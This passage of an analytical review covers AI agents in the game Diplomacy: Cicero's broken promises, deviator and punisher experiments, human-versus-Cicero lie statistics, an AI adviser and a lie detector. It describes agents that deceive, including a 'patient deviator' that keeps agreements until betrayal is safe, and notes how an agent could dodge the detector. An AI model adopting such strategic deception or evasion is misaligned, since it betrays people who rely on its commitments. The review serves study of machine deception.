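Meta also released the code and let researchers request the models, so someone could recreate the position before the promise to England and run the planner again. The planner relies on random sampling, so one rerun might not produce the original plan, but many reruns could show how often Cicero planned to support England at that point. *AI Deception* includes messages with its examples but no such test.

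The team's best-known statements about Cicero changing its mind do not rebut this evidence either. They date from late 2022, months before Park and colleagues published their examples. In them, Lewis and the Q&A team explained how Cicero worked and did not discuss the North Sea messages.

Neither side had measured how often Cicero deceived people compared with how often people deceived each other. A later study did, and USC Viterbi reports that Cicero was less deceptive than the human players. Phrases such as "expert liar" are therefore hard to justify, though Cicero still dropped some promises, which could harm players who relied on them.

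### When honesty pays

Meta had a practical reason to want honest messages. MetaAI_Official wrote that the best players lie very rarely, because lying destroys the trust they have built. Vice adds that casual players have more need to manipulate others because they lack the tactical skill to find the best moves, while strong players can use lasting alliances to carry out more complex plans.

But a player may do better still by being honest nearly all the time and betraying someone at the right moment. *We need to talk about Cicero* quotes Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, as saying that top players "pick their moments to be ruthless". Walsh also points out that honesty works less well once opponents know that a player will never betray them. They no longer need to guard against that player and can use their units elsewhere.

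Two weeks after Meta announced Cicero, Kramár and colleagues published an experiment testing when players benefit from keeping agreements. All the players were machines. The researchers started with agents trained for no-press Diplomacy, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning, and gave them simple ways to make agreements. The agents did not use ordinary language, so the terms of each agreement were unambiguous.

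Each agreement covered only the next turn. Under one set of rules, two agents made peace only if both proposed it. Peace barred each from attacking the other's units, entering the other's supply centres or helping anyone else do so. Under the other set, agents proposed exact orders for both sides. Every agent then chose one proposal, and two agents had a deal if they chose the same one.

To find a good deal, an agent simulated the next turn with and without it. It then looked for a balance between the two sides' gains, using a standard idea called the Nash bargaining solution. This favours the deal with the largest value of

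(*uᵢ* − *dᵢ*) × (*uⱼ* − *dⱼ*)

where *u* is a player's expected result with the deal and *d* is its expected result without one. Suppose one deal would raise two players' chances of winning by 5 and 1 percentage points, while another would raise each by 3. The products are 5 and 9, so the agents prefer the second deal. A lopsided offer scores badly even when the total gain is the same, which makes sense in a setting where the other side can refuse.

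When agreements were binding, agents that could agree on exact orders won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents that chose their moves in the same way. Agents that could make peace agreements won up to 56% more often than silent ones. The advantage grew as more of the seven players could negotiate, because each had more potential partners.

### Breaking agreements and punishing those who do

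Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their agreements. The simplest of these "deviators" ignored the deals they had made. A more calculating version chose the move that would be best if its partner kept the deal. Against agents that always kept their word, even to partners who had broken theirs, the calculating deviators won two to three times as often.

The researchers tried two defences. In one, an agent refused to make any more deals with a player who had broken one. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes removed it. In the other, an agent tried to hurt the offender for the rest of the game. When choosing its moves, it maximised

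*Vᵢ* − α*Vⱼ*

where *Vᵢ* is its own chance of winning, *Vⱼ* is the offender's, and α sets the strength of the punishment. The researchers used α = 1. Suppose one move gives the punisher a 20% chance of winning and the offender 25%, while another gives them 18% and 15%. The first move scores −5 and the second scores 3, so the punisher gives up two points of its own to take ten from the offender.

Punishing agents that broke agreements was the stronger defence. When punishers outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the punishers. The threat of punishment had no downside while everyone kept their agreements, because the punishers then behaved like ordinary negotiators.

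A deviator that attacks at the first small gain is easy to deter, so the team also trained a more patient one. It kept every agreement until breaking one would bring a large enough gain and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. The researchers adjusted both thresholds so that it would win as often as possible against six punishers.

| The patient deviator's best results | Peace agreements | Exact orders |
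|---|---|---|
| Wins compared with a punisher | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| Share of agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn on which it broke an agreement | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games in which it broke one | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Its overall advantage was tiny. If every game had a winner, winning 1.7% more often than each of six rivals would mean winning about 14.5% of games, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. The threat of punishment had led an agent with no built-in preference for honesty to keep almost all its agreements. Kramár and colleagues note that people sometimes play Diplomacy the same way, keeping their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

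The arrangement is not fully stable. When many players break agreements, punishing them hurts the punisher's own results, so a punisher may do better by stopping or by breaking agreements itself. The researchers suggest that repeated play against the same opponents or a system for tracking reputations could help. Cicero's league had little of either, because it hid usernames during games.

These results may not carry over directly to people. The agents could see every breach, never misunderstood an agreement and never forgave. People argue about what a vague promise meant, accept excuses and sometimes stay with an ally who has betrayed them. They may also punish out of anger long after it stops helping them. The agents' final training did not keep them close to human play either, so even their moves may differ from people's.

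Cicero was more like the calculating deviator than the patient one. Both looked for the best reply to what they expected the other players to do, but Cicero did not assume that its partners would keep their word. Unlike the patient deviator, it did not wait until betrayal was safe, because it had no estimate of how a broken promise would affect later negotiations. So its betrayals may have been less well timed than those of an agent designed to exploit trust.

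The patient deviator would be harder to recognise because it kept almost all its promises. But it kept them only while the other players were strong enough to punish betrayal, so a high rate of kept promises is weak evidence of how an agent will behave once its partners can no longer retaliate.

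## Games in which people knew a machine was playing, 2024

To test what happens when people know a machine is playing, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 full-press games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, which filled the remaining seats. The players had to work out for themselves which powers Cicero controlled. In DeepMind's experiment, by contrast, the agents made agreements only with each other, and the people in Meta's league did not know that one of their partners was a machine.

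The players came from Diplomacy forums and earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Games typically ended after 14 rounds of movement, each with ten minutes of negotiation, twice as long as in the league. Before negotiating in each round, people entered their planned moves. They labelled every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false. They also guessed which opponents were machines. The researchers could therefore compare what players planned, said and did with what their partners believed, which they could not do with the league's records.

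People took 69 of the 168 seats and Cicero took 99. Cicero sent 20,270 of the 27,665 messages, an average of about 205 per seat, compared with 107 per seat for people.

### Twenty wins in 24 games

Copies of Cicero won 20 of the games. But they held 59% of the seats, so they would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. In that case the chance of 20 or more wins would have been about 1%, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. On average, a copy of Cicero won 20% of its games and a person won 6%.

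The average number of supply centres at the end of the game also favoured Cicero.

| Power | People | Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people keep up better when they play a power that needs careful coordination, such as Italy, which has to manage both armies and fleets. But some of these averages come from very few games. Only five people played England, for example, while 14 played France.

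The paper concludes that Cicero's strategy is superhuman. Cicero was clearly stronger than these players, but each of them faced about four copies of it. The copies share a planner and a model of how people play, so they can probably predict each other unusually well. The study did not measure how much this helped them. Meta's league, where a single Cicero played six people, is a cleaner test of its strength.

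Mowshowitz had expected Cicero to do worse with more time to talk. It still won when players had ten minutes, though slower formats allow far longer.

### Copies of Cicero talking to each other

To find out how much Cicero gained from talking, the researchers also ran 180 games without people. Seven copies of Cicero played each game. Three of them, chosen at random, could send messages to each other, and the other four played in silence. The three talkers wrote normally in 60 games. In another 60, only messages about game actions got through. In the last 60, the talkers sent random messages from old human games. These messages matched the sender's power and the year, so they looked a little more convincing, but they had nothing to do with the position on the board.

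The researchers picked out the messages about game actions with a parser, a program that turns a sentence into a machine-readable statement of its meaning. They trained it on human messages their annotators had marked. This training raised its score from 22.8 to 66.6 on a standard 0-to-100 measure of agreement with human annotators. They used the same parser to find promises and suggestions in the games with people, so its mistakes affect those results too.

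The content of players' messages made almost no difference to their results. Players whose messages were limited to game actions finished with 0.2 more centres than those who sent random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), and those who wrote normally did no better. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which describes a system for testing language models on the game, concludes from the study that Cicero succeeded mainly through strategy, and that special training in communication may matter less than researchers had thought. The machine-only games are weak evidence for the second claim. A copy of Cicero needs few messages to predict another copy, so it has less to gain from talking to one than to a human ally. In Brown and colleagues' simulated games, too, extra messages had barely helped Cicero against copies of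 itself. The confidence interval also includes a gain of 0.9 centres, nearly a fifth of an average player's total.

Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a better test, in which people would play five to ten games against a Cicero that could send only messages about moves. If Cicero won as often as before, its other messages had probably added little to its success.

### Getting another player to change plans

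People entered their plans before each round, which made it possible to measure persuasion. A suggested move counts as successful persuasion if it was not in the recipient's plan before the talks but is in the orders the recipient finally submits.

Suppose France plans to leave its army in Burgundy where it is, and England asks it to support an attack on the Ruhr. If France then orders the support, England has persuaded it. If France had planned the support all along, the same request would not count as persuasion, even if England's message kept France from changing its mind.

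People and Cicero both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages, but they had different rates of success.

| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about half as likely to adopt a suggestion from Cicero as one from another person. Some may have distrusted it because they thought it was a machine, and others may have found its suggestions less useful. Cicero's rate may also have been lower because it requests only moves that it predicts are reasonably likely. Some of these were probably moves the person already planned to make, so they could not count as persuasion.

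Cicero made up for some of this by writing more. At these rates, its messages changed people's plans about 60 times over the 24 games, while messages from other people did so about 40 times. Both figures are rough, partly because the measure can't show why a player changed plans. For example, France might have ordered the support because of something Germany wrote. But the automatic method was fairly accurate at finding cases that fit the definition. In a sample the researchers checked, 81% of the cases it found were correct, and it found 72% of all the actual cases.

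In a survey with 42 responses, 29% agreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, and 52% disagreed. For other players, 33% agreed and 31% disagreed. People evidently found Cicero harder to work with than other players, although a substantial minority managed it.

### The lies people told and the lies they suspected

People marked 318 (4.3%) of their own messages as lies, close to the 5% that Peskov and colleagues had found in games between people. They sent 273 of these lies to Cicero and 45 to each other.

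People lied in 5.3% of their messages to Cicero (273 of 5,151) and 2.0% of their messages to each other (45 of 2,276), so they lied to Cicero 2.7 times as often. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 3.7% and 0.6%, a sixfold difference, because they divide both counts of lies by all 7,395 messages that people sent. This makes the difference look much larger than it was, because people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other.

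The paper's explanation is that people lied to Cicero because they believed it would not hold a grudge. This fits Mowshowitz's argument that fear of revenge had protected Cicero in the league. But Cicero was also usually the strongest player on the board, so people may have lied to stop it. Players' recorded guesses about who was a machine could help separate these explanations. If people lied because they did not fear a grudge, they should have lied less to copies of Cicero that they mistook for people.

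People also suspected Cicero more than they suspected each other, marking as lies 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero and 7.1% of those they received from other people. These suspicions are a poor guide to who was lying. Recipients marked 162 messages as lies in total, but caught five of the 45 lies that people told each other. Marking the same number at random would have caught about three.

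Nobody can make the same check for Cicero, because it did not label its messages. The higher rate of suspicion therefore shows how people felt about Cicero's messages but not how many were deceptive. In the survey, 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, but only 17% said the same of the AI players.

### Who broke more promises

The researchers used the parser to detect broken commitments by people and by Cicero in the same way.

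| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| A person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| A person to a person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

People suspected Cicero about twice as often as they suspected each other, but Cicero broke promises to them only about half as often as other people did. The report that Cicero was less deceptive than human players is based on this evidence.

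The detector made many mistakes, though. Experts checked 4,792 messages and found 28 broken commitments. The detector flagged 39 messages, but only 20 of them were among those 28. Its precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 0.51, and its recall (the share of real cases it caught) was 0.71. In one false alarm, Turkey asked Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy answered, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged." The parser interpreted this as a promise to move to Serbia. It also extracted moves that nobody had promised from short replies such as "Sure."

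These false alarms could affect the comparison, depending on whose messages caused them. In the sample, the detector wrongly flagged about 0.4% of messages. If that rate was the same for everyone, removing the false alarms leaves about 0.4% for Cicero's messages to people, 0.8% for people's messages to Cicero and 1.1% for people's messages to each other, which makes Cicero look even better. But the detector may have wrongly flagged mainly people's messages, since Cicero's filters remove many very short replies. In an extreme case, where half of the flags on messages between people were wrong and all the flags on Cicero's messages to people were right, the two rates would be equal. The paper does not give the detector's precision separately for each kind of sender.

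Counting broken commitments per message also favours a player who writes a lot. Cicero sent each human opponent about 26 messages per game, while people sent each other about 16. Over a whole game, Cicero was only slightly more reliable than people. A person could expect a detected broken commitment from about one in five of the copies of Cicero they faced and from about one in four of their human opponents.

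The detector also looked only for particular moves and checked no further back than the previous message. It could not catch a false promise of alliance, such as this one from a human playing Italy to Cicero, which was playing Turkey: "Of course! As long as you don't build too many fleets". It also missed Germany agreeing with France to keep their border free of units and then moving into the Ruhr. Critics had complained about Cicero breaking very similar agreements, so the low rate in the table does not address that complaint.

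People also broke promises that they had apparently meant. In one game Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear, and France agreed, marked the message as true and then moved into Burgundy. Experts judged 16 of 1,611 sampled messages from people to be deceptive, but the senders had labelled only three of those 16 as lies. Some senders may have mislabelled their messages, and others had probably changed their minds without saying so, which is how Meta explained Cicero's broken promises.

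The study therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that Cicero probably kept specific promises about the coming turn at least as well as the people it played against.

### Whether players could identify Cicero

According to Wongkamjan and colleagues, people could reliably, though not perfectly, identify Cicero. They measured this with the F-score, which combines the precision and recall of the players' guesses:

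*F* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F-score combines precision, the share of a player's machine guesses that were correct, and recall, the share of machines the player identified. The average F-score rose from 0.58 after the first round of movement to 0.81 by the end of the game. People playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77, and those who had played against it before scored higher.

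In a game with three people and four copies of Cicero, four of each person's six opponents are machines, so a score of 0.81 is less impressive than it seems. Two ways of guessing that require no skill would give the following results.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for each opponent | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Call every opponent a machine | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

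The number of people varied between games, so calling every opponent a machine would have scored between 0.76 and 0.81 on average. Players could have produced the whole rise from 0.58 to 0.81 by guessing at random in the first round and calling every opponent a machine by the last. In a game like those in Meta's league, with one machine among six opponents, calling every opponent a machine would score only 0.29.

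This assumes that the researchers scored players on finding the machines, which the paper implies but does not state. If they scored players on finding the people, a player who called every opponent human would get only about 0.5, and 0.81 would be a good result.

The players may well have grown more suspicious in general. The researchers had told them there was a computer in the game, and someone who expected only one would at first have named too few players as machines. Returning players knew from experience that there could be several, which might explain their better scores even if they were no better at recognising Cicero's style.

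But the players lied to Cicero more than to each other, believed it less and took up fewer of its suggestions. Cicero's strength and writing style could explain some of this even if nobody recognised it, but the differences would be surprising if players had no idea which opponents were machines. The number of messages was also an easy clue. In the survey, 29% of players agreed that they could identify all the AIs and 33% disagreed.

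People probably did better than chance at identifying Cicero, but the F-score does not show that they were reliable. The most useful missing number is how often they mistook another person for Cicero, a mistake that a player who called everyone a machine would have made every time.

### Newer language models are harder to spot

Cicero's language model was small even by 2022 standards, so these results are weak evidence of whether people could identify a newer system. The closest evidence comes from the Turing test, in which someone questions a person and a machine by text and tries to decide which is which.

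Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games with students and paid online participants. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. The researchers had told both models to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and Llama 3.1 to 38%. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s included for comparison, scored 23%.

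In a second experiment, Jones and Bergen lengthened every game to 15 minutes, and the judges still took the newer GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time. People who knew about language models or often used chatbots were no better at judging. Students chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69% of their games, even though they could ask each other about campus life.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got almost the opposite result. Their judges had unlimited time and correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. The researchers suggest that time limits may explain why models passed earlier tests. But half of their own games ended within 12 minutes, and they found no significant link between a game's length and the judge's accuracy. The choice of model and instructions is a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and its instructions asked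 for formal language, almost the reverse of the persona that had worked well for Jones and Bergen.

Judges also tend to rely on the wrong clues. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, expecting it to perform poorly because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. In the 23 assessments that gave this reason, the judges were right twice and wrong 15 times. Questions aimed at known weaknesses of language models worked better.

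In Diplomacy, unlike in these tests, several people and machines may be talking at once. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people joined three-minute group chats with small, freely available models, four participants to a room. They correctly identified about two thirds of the other humans, but half of the participants they labelled human were machines. The models were recognisable partly because they wrote too much, and the same may be true of Cicero. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people read group discussions instead of joining them and picked out the human discussion 61% of the time, only modestly better than guessing.

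Practice may help people detect machines. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) had groups of middle school pupils chat with each other and with an equal number of AI doubles that imitated them. The pupils became better at finding the doubles over repeated games, even as the doubles received more personal information. They did so by paying less attention to writing style and more to what they knew about each other. Strangers in an anonymous Diplomacy league would not have that knowledge, but they would have a record of each other's moves, which none of these conversation tests provides.

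A player who suspected that an opponent was a machine could also ask a language model, but this would probably not help much. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a French experiment in which seven models from around mid-2025 questioned hidden partners and judged whether they were human. The models correctly identified 123 of 140 people but only 3 of 98 machines, because they judged almost everyone to be human.

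## AI as adviser and lie detector for human players, 2024–2025

People who played against Cicero usually faced a stronger opponent and caught few of the lies they were told. Some of the researchers behind the disclosed games then used AI to help human players. In one study, Cicero advised people during a game. Another used Cicero's estimates of a position's value to look for lies in players' messages.

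### Turning Cicero into an adviser

Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, built an adviser called Pholus. It suggests to each human player the orders and messages that Cicero would produce in that player's place, and recomputes them whenever the player sends a message. Each suggested message names a recipient and takes account of the moves the player has entered so far.

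In one example, a player controlling Austria was considering an opening that relied on Italy and Russia to cooperate while Austria took Serbia and Greece. Pholus suggested a more defensive opening. The player chose a third option, allying with Italy against Turkey and using the army in Vienna to guard against a Russian attack.

The team ran 12 games with 41 players, two to five in each game, and Cicero also played as an opponent. The format was the same as in the earlier disclosed games. The veterans came from Diplomacy websites and tournaments. The novices came from university board game clubs and had never played Diplomacy or learned its rules.

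Every turn, the software randomly gave each player suggested messages, suggested moves, both, or neither. The same person therefore played with and without advice, which reduces the effect of differences in skill. But a player who got a good plan on one turn could keep following it on the next, when Pholus gave no advice. This would make the advice look less useful than it was.

### How often players took the advice

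| | Move suggestions | Accepted | Message suggestions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 872 | 32.6% | 1,413 | 6.3% |
| Veterans | 2,807 | 6.4% | 2,912 | 3.4% |

Novices accepted Pholus's move advice five times as often as veterans did. Both groups mostly wrote their own messages. Acceptance rates probably understate how much people used Pholus, because it produced new suggestions after every message and a player could not use them all. Veterans also said in a survey that the suggested moves often matched their own, in which case they had nothing to accept.

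Gu and colleagues therefore also measured agreement, the share of a player's orders that matched the suggested ones. Novices' agreement averaged 80% at the start of a turn, and 46% of their sets of orders matched exactly. By the end of the turn, agreement had dropped by 10% and exact matches by 8%. Gu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that novices did not follow the advice blindly.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. People who barely know the rules are unlikely to think of Cicero's moves so often, so many novices may have started by copying the advice. They may then have changed their orders because of what other players told them, without doubting Pholus. It would help to know how often novices chose Cicero's moves on turns when they could not see the advice.

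It is also hard to tell how much players borrowed from the suggested messages. The team scored each suggestion from 0 to 1 for how similar its meaning was to the message the player sent, and concluded that many messages were small variations on the advice. For example, "Bounce in Galicia again?" and "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?" scored 0.74. But the scores are not very reliable. When Pholus suggested warning Turkey of a Russian attack, a novice wrote "I'm going to hold Mars" instead, and this pair scored 0.55, almost the same as two messages in which Germany turned down a request for the same reason (0.56).

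### How far novices caught up

To estimate the effect of advice, Gu and colleagues fitted a model of how many supply centres a player gains in a turn:

expected gain = effect of the power + effect of the turn number + effect of experience + effect of the advice

Having no advice lowered the expected gain by about 0.05 centres a turn, which would add up to 0.7 centres over 14 turns. Suggested moves alone had a small positive effect, suggested messages alone had a negative effect, and the two together had the largest positive effect. This fits the earlier finding that Cicero is better at choosing moves than at talking, though effects this small could easily be noise in data from 1,070 player turns.

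The paper reports that novices with both kinds of advice reached the level of veterans. The model as described treats advice as equally helpful to everyone and did not estimate its benefit to novices separately. The result comes from adding the general benefit of advice to the penalty for inexperience, so a veteran with the same advice would still be ahead.

The novices' results are more direct evidence. In the five games where novices received both kinds of advice, one novice was eliminated and the other four finished with more centres than they started with. Three or four players are normally eliminated in a game, so this is a good result for people who had just learned the rules. However, five games are very few, and novices who played Cicero's moves may have been unusually easy for the copies of Cicero at the table to predict. This may have given them an advantage they would lack in a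 game between people.

Human players still did worse than Cicero, which won eight of the 12 games. People held about half the seats, so with equal skill they would have won about six games, but they won at most four. In the earlier disclosed games, they won four when they would have won about ten with equal skill. The advice may explain the improvement, but different people played and the numbers are small.

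### Good advice for a different player

When a player wanted to ally with another power, Pholus sometimes suggested strong moves that the other power would see as hostile. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice suited Cicero's aims better than the player's. Players willing to make short-term sacrifices for an alliance found the advice less useful, and some called it short-sighted in complicated positions. Cicero's planning gives little weight to keeping promises, but a player who breaks one on Pholus's advice has to deal with an angry ally on the next turn.

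In one game, Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. When Russia asked about the attack, Pholus suggested excuses for Italy's player to send, including "I thought you were lying". The player judged better than Pholus which conversation mattered, ignoring the excuses and asking Turkey, which had a unit next to Warsaw, to support the Italian army there. Turkey agreed, and Italy kept Warsaw.

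Research on chess suggests another reason why a strong program's top move can be bad advice. The move may work only if the player follows it up as the program would. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* describes a method that recommends the move leading to the best position for a human player, judged from many human games. In simulations, its moves usually helped more than those of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine. In a study of 20 people and 600 games, the method improved the results of weak and average players. Pholus did not adjust its advice for what a novice could manage on the following turn.

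A player must therefore learn when to rely on the adviser, which is difficult in Diplomacy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted their trust to an assistant's reliability only when they learned the right answers. Diplomacy players never find out what would have happened if they had made the moves they rejected. They also can't learn much from a bad result, because good advice can fail when an ally breaks a promise.

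### Testing an offer by what a betrayal would be worth

A warning about a lie is easier to check, because the orders soon show whether a player kept a promise for that turn. The detector in *Should I Trust You?* looks for offers that are too good to be true. A parser first turns a message into proposed orders for both sides. Cicero's value model, which estimates each player's share of the final score, then evaluates the outcomes if the recipient agrees or refuses and if the proposer keeps or breaks its word.

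The detector calculates three differences, named after the stages of a confidence trick:

bait = *uᵢ*(accept, keep) − *uᵢ*(refuse, keep)

switch = *uᵢ*(accept, keep) − *uᵢ*(accept, betray)

edge = *uⱼ*(accept, betray) − *uⱼ*(refuse, betray)

Here *uᵢ* is the value to the recipient and *uⱼ* the value to the proposer. The bait is what the recipient would gain from an honest offer. The switch is what the recipient loses if it accepts and the proposer betrays it. The edge is how much more the proposer gains from a betrayal because the recipient believed the offer.

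Suppose France again offers to support an English attack from Belgium into the Ruhr. England could accept, or stay in Belgium with support from its fleet. France could keep its promise or attack Belgium. The shares of the final score might be as follows, using invented values.

| England's choice | England's share if France keeps its promise | England's share if France attacks Belgium | France's share if France attacks Belgium |
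|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the Ruhr | 20% | 9% | 21% |
| Stay in Belgium | 16% | 15% | 17% |

The bait is 20 − 16 = 4 points, the switch is 20 − 9 = 11 points and the edge is 21 − 17 = 4 points. By accepting, England gains 4 points if France is honest and loses 6 if France is not. England should therefore accept only if it thinks France is more than 60% likely to be honest.

Bait, switch and edge cannot provide that probability. They measure how much a betrayal would help France and hurt England, but France might make the same offer and mean it. In preliminary tests, a rule that flagged messages when all three values were high was right only 14% of the time. The full detector therefore combines the values with the wording of the message, using a small neural network trained on messages that players had labelled as true or false.

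In one game the paper describes, Austria asked Italy to support the Austrian army in Serbia while planning to attack the Italian army in Trieste. The bait was 0.054 and the edge 0.011. The switch was 0.102, meaning that Italy stood to lose about ten percentage points of the final score, compared with an honest deal, if it agreed and Austria betrayed it.

### How well the detector worked

The main test used 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, from the games that Peskov and colleagues had collected. The detector flagged 20 messages, of which 19 were lies. The researchers compared the detector with the players' own suspicions in the original study and with a general-purpose language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model received the board, the message and Cicero's prediction of the sender's orders.

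| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama, asked whether the sender was deceptive | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama, asked whether the predicted orders fitted the message | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Players | 25.2% | 20.3% |

The detector found only slightly more of the lies than people did, but raised far fewer false alarms. At the players' rates, someone reading the same 1,000 messages would catch about 16 lies and wrongly suspect about 48 honest messages. The detector's one false alarm was an offer from Germany to Russia, which Germany honored even though it could have gained by breaking its promise.

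When asked directly, Llama called 45.5% of the messages deceptive, including 412 true ones. Its precision was barely better than the 8% expected from flagging messages at random, since 8% of them were lies. Among other errors, it treated any difference between a message and Cicero's prediction as a sign of deceit, although a player often has several sensible moves. Asking it to reason step by step did not help, and giving it the bait, switch and edge values lowered its precision to 8.1%. These results are weak evidence about newer and much larger models, but they suggest that a language model needs more than a list of useful numbers to judge an offer.

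The 95% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 20 flags. The training and test messages also came from the same 12 games, so the network may have learned something about those players. A second test used messages from webDiplomacy, where nobody had labelled the lies. The detector flagged 1.4% of them, and people who compared the flagged messages with the senders' orders judged 72.7% to be deceptive. The 72.7% figure is probably a better guide to the detector's performance in new games, though the check relied on broken commitments and could not show what the senders had believed.

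*Should I Trust You?* also leaves unclear how much Cicero's values add, because it does not test the same network on the wording alone. An older language-based detector that also took account of players' strength had a precision of 26.3% and a recall of 17.1%, but it differed from the paper's network in other ways too.

*PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that tries to detect lies in the same collection of games without a value model. The program uses the wording of messages, including hedges and pronouns, along with facts such as the season and the players' scores. Its F-score of 0.60 cannot be compared directly with the Cicero-based detector's 0.38, because the 0.60 is an average of the F-scores for lies and for true messages, while the 0.38 is for lies alone. True messages make up 95% of the total, so a program that called every message true would average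 0.49. Scored the same way, the Cicero-based detector gets 0.67, although the two test samples differ.

### The lies that passed

The detector missed 61 of the 80 lies. In 41 of these, the parser found no proposed moves, so the value model had nothing to evaluate. *Should I Trust You?* classifies all 41 as something other than deceptive moves. The parser made mistakes in the other 20, and correcting them by hand raised recall from 23.8% to 30%. Among messages that explicitly proposed moves, the detector caught 41.3% of the lies, with a precision of 86.8%.

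A rough keyword sort classified only 286 of the 842 lies in the full collection as deceptive moves. Kuwar and colleagues quote a lie from Italy that begins "We're friends, right?" and claims that every message Italy had sent was true. Such a message has no bait or switch to calculate, but it may do more damage than a false offer of support because it makes the recipient more likely to believe the next offer.

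The method would also have trouble detecting a lie that benefits the liar only after several turns. It estimates what each side could gain from its orders this turn, and Cicero's value model ignores messages. If a player kept several small promises to prepare for a large betrayal, the method would have little to detect until the turn of the betrayal.

The researchers want the detector to create "friction", a pause in which a player reconsiders a suspicious offer. In the earlier disclosed games, each person received about 134 messages. At the rates in the webDiplomacy test, the detector would flag about two of them, usually correctly, whereas Llama would flag about 55. Two warnings a game seem few enough for players to take seriously.

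The greater risk is that players would trust every message the detector didn't flag. In the test with 80 lies, 8% of all messages were false, compared with 6.2% of unflagged messages. An unflagged message was therefore only slightly more likely to be honest than the average message. A player who stopped checking unflagged offers could end up worse off than one with no detector.

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have tested the detector in live games, so it is unknown whether players would heed its warnings or wrongly take the lack of a warning as a sign of honesty. The people who wrote the messages in the main test also did not know that a program would examine them. *Should I Trust You?* warns that work on detection could help future systems hide their deception. An agent with access to Cicero's value model, which Meta has released, could calculate the bait, switch and edge of its own offers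 and avoid those the detector would be most likely to flag.

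## General-purpose language models at the board, 2025–2026

Since 2025, researchers have had general-purpose language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini play full-press Diplomacy from written instructions alone. Unlike Cicero, these models have no special training for the game. The same model chooses the moves and writes the messages, and no filter checks that the messages match the moves.

In these studies, models play against other models. No general-purpose model seems to have played against people in any published game from 2025 or 2026. The results therefore show how models treat each other, and are only indirect evidence of how one would treat a human ally.

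### How an untrained model can play

A language model reads and writes text, so software has to describe the board in words and turn the model's answers into orders. *Democratizing Diplomacy* presents software that does this well enough for fairly small models to finish a game. For a model playing Italy, for example, the entry for Venice lists who holds the region, which unit is there and what lies next to it. It also gives routes to the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centres Italy does not hold. The software calculates these routes separately for armies and fleets.

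The model also receives every unit's position, the results of recent orders and a list of legal orders. It carries its plans from turn to turn in its own notes, which consist of goals, a private diary and a rating of its relationship with each other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally.

Each turn begins with rounds of negotiation, three in the main tests. All seven models write at the same time, privately or to all the players. Each model then summarises its agreements, notes whether it intends to keep them, and updates its goals and ratings. It then explains its reasoning and writes its orders. If an answer is late or an order is invalid, the software prompts the model again, and if that fails, the unit holds.

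Suppose a model playing France has promised to support the English army's move from Belgium to the Ruhr. According to its instructions, it will not see the full negotiation log when it writes its orders, so it must record the promise in its summary. It then has to write "A BUR S A BEL - RUH", meaning that the army in Burgundy supports the army going from Belgium to the Ruhr. The list of legal orders covers France's own moves and support for French units, but not support for other powers' units, which the model must work out from the map.

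The researchers improved the instructions by replaying a single turn many times with different wording. Repeating the legal moves in a short list helped a small model, Devstral Small, write more successful orders. So did leaving out the record of earlier orders, which models tended to imitate. Explaining support orders with 12 examples also helped, but mostly with ordinary moves, and the success rate of support orders barely changed.

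### Agents with extra training or planning

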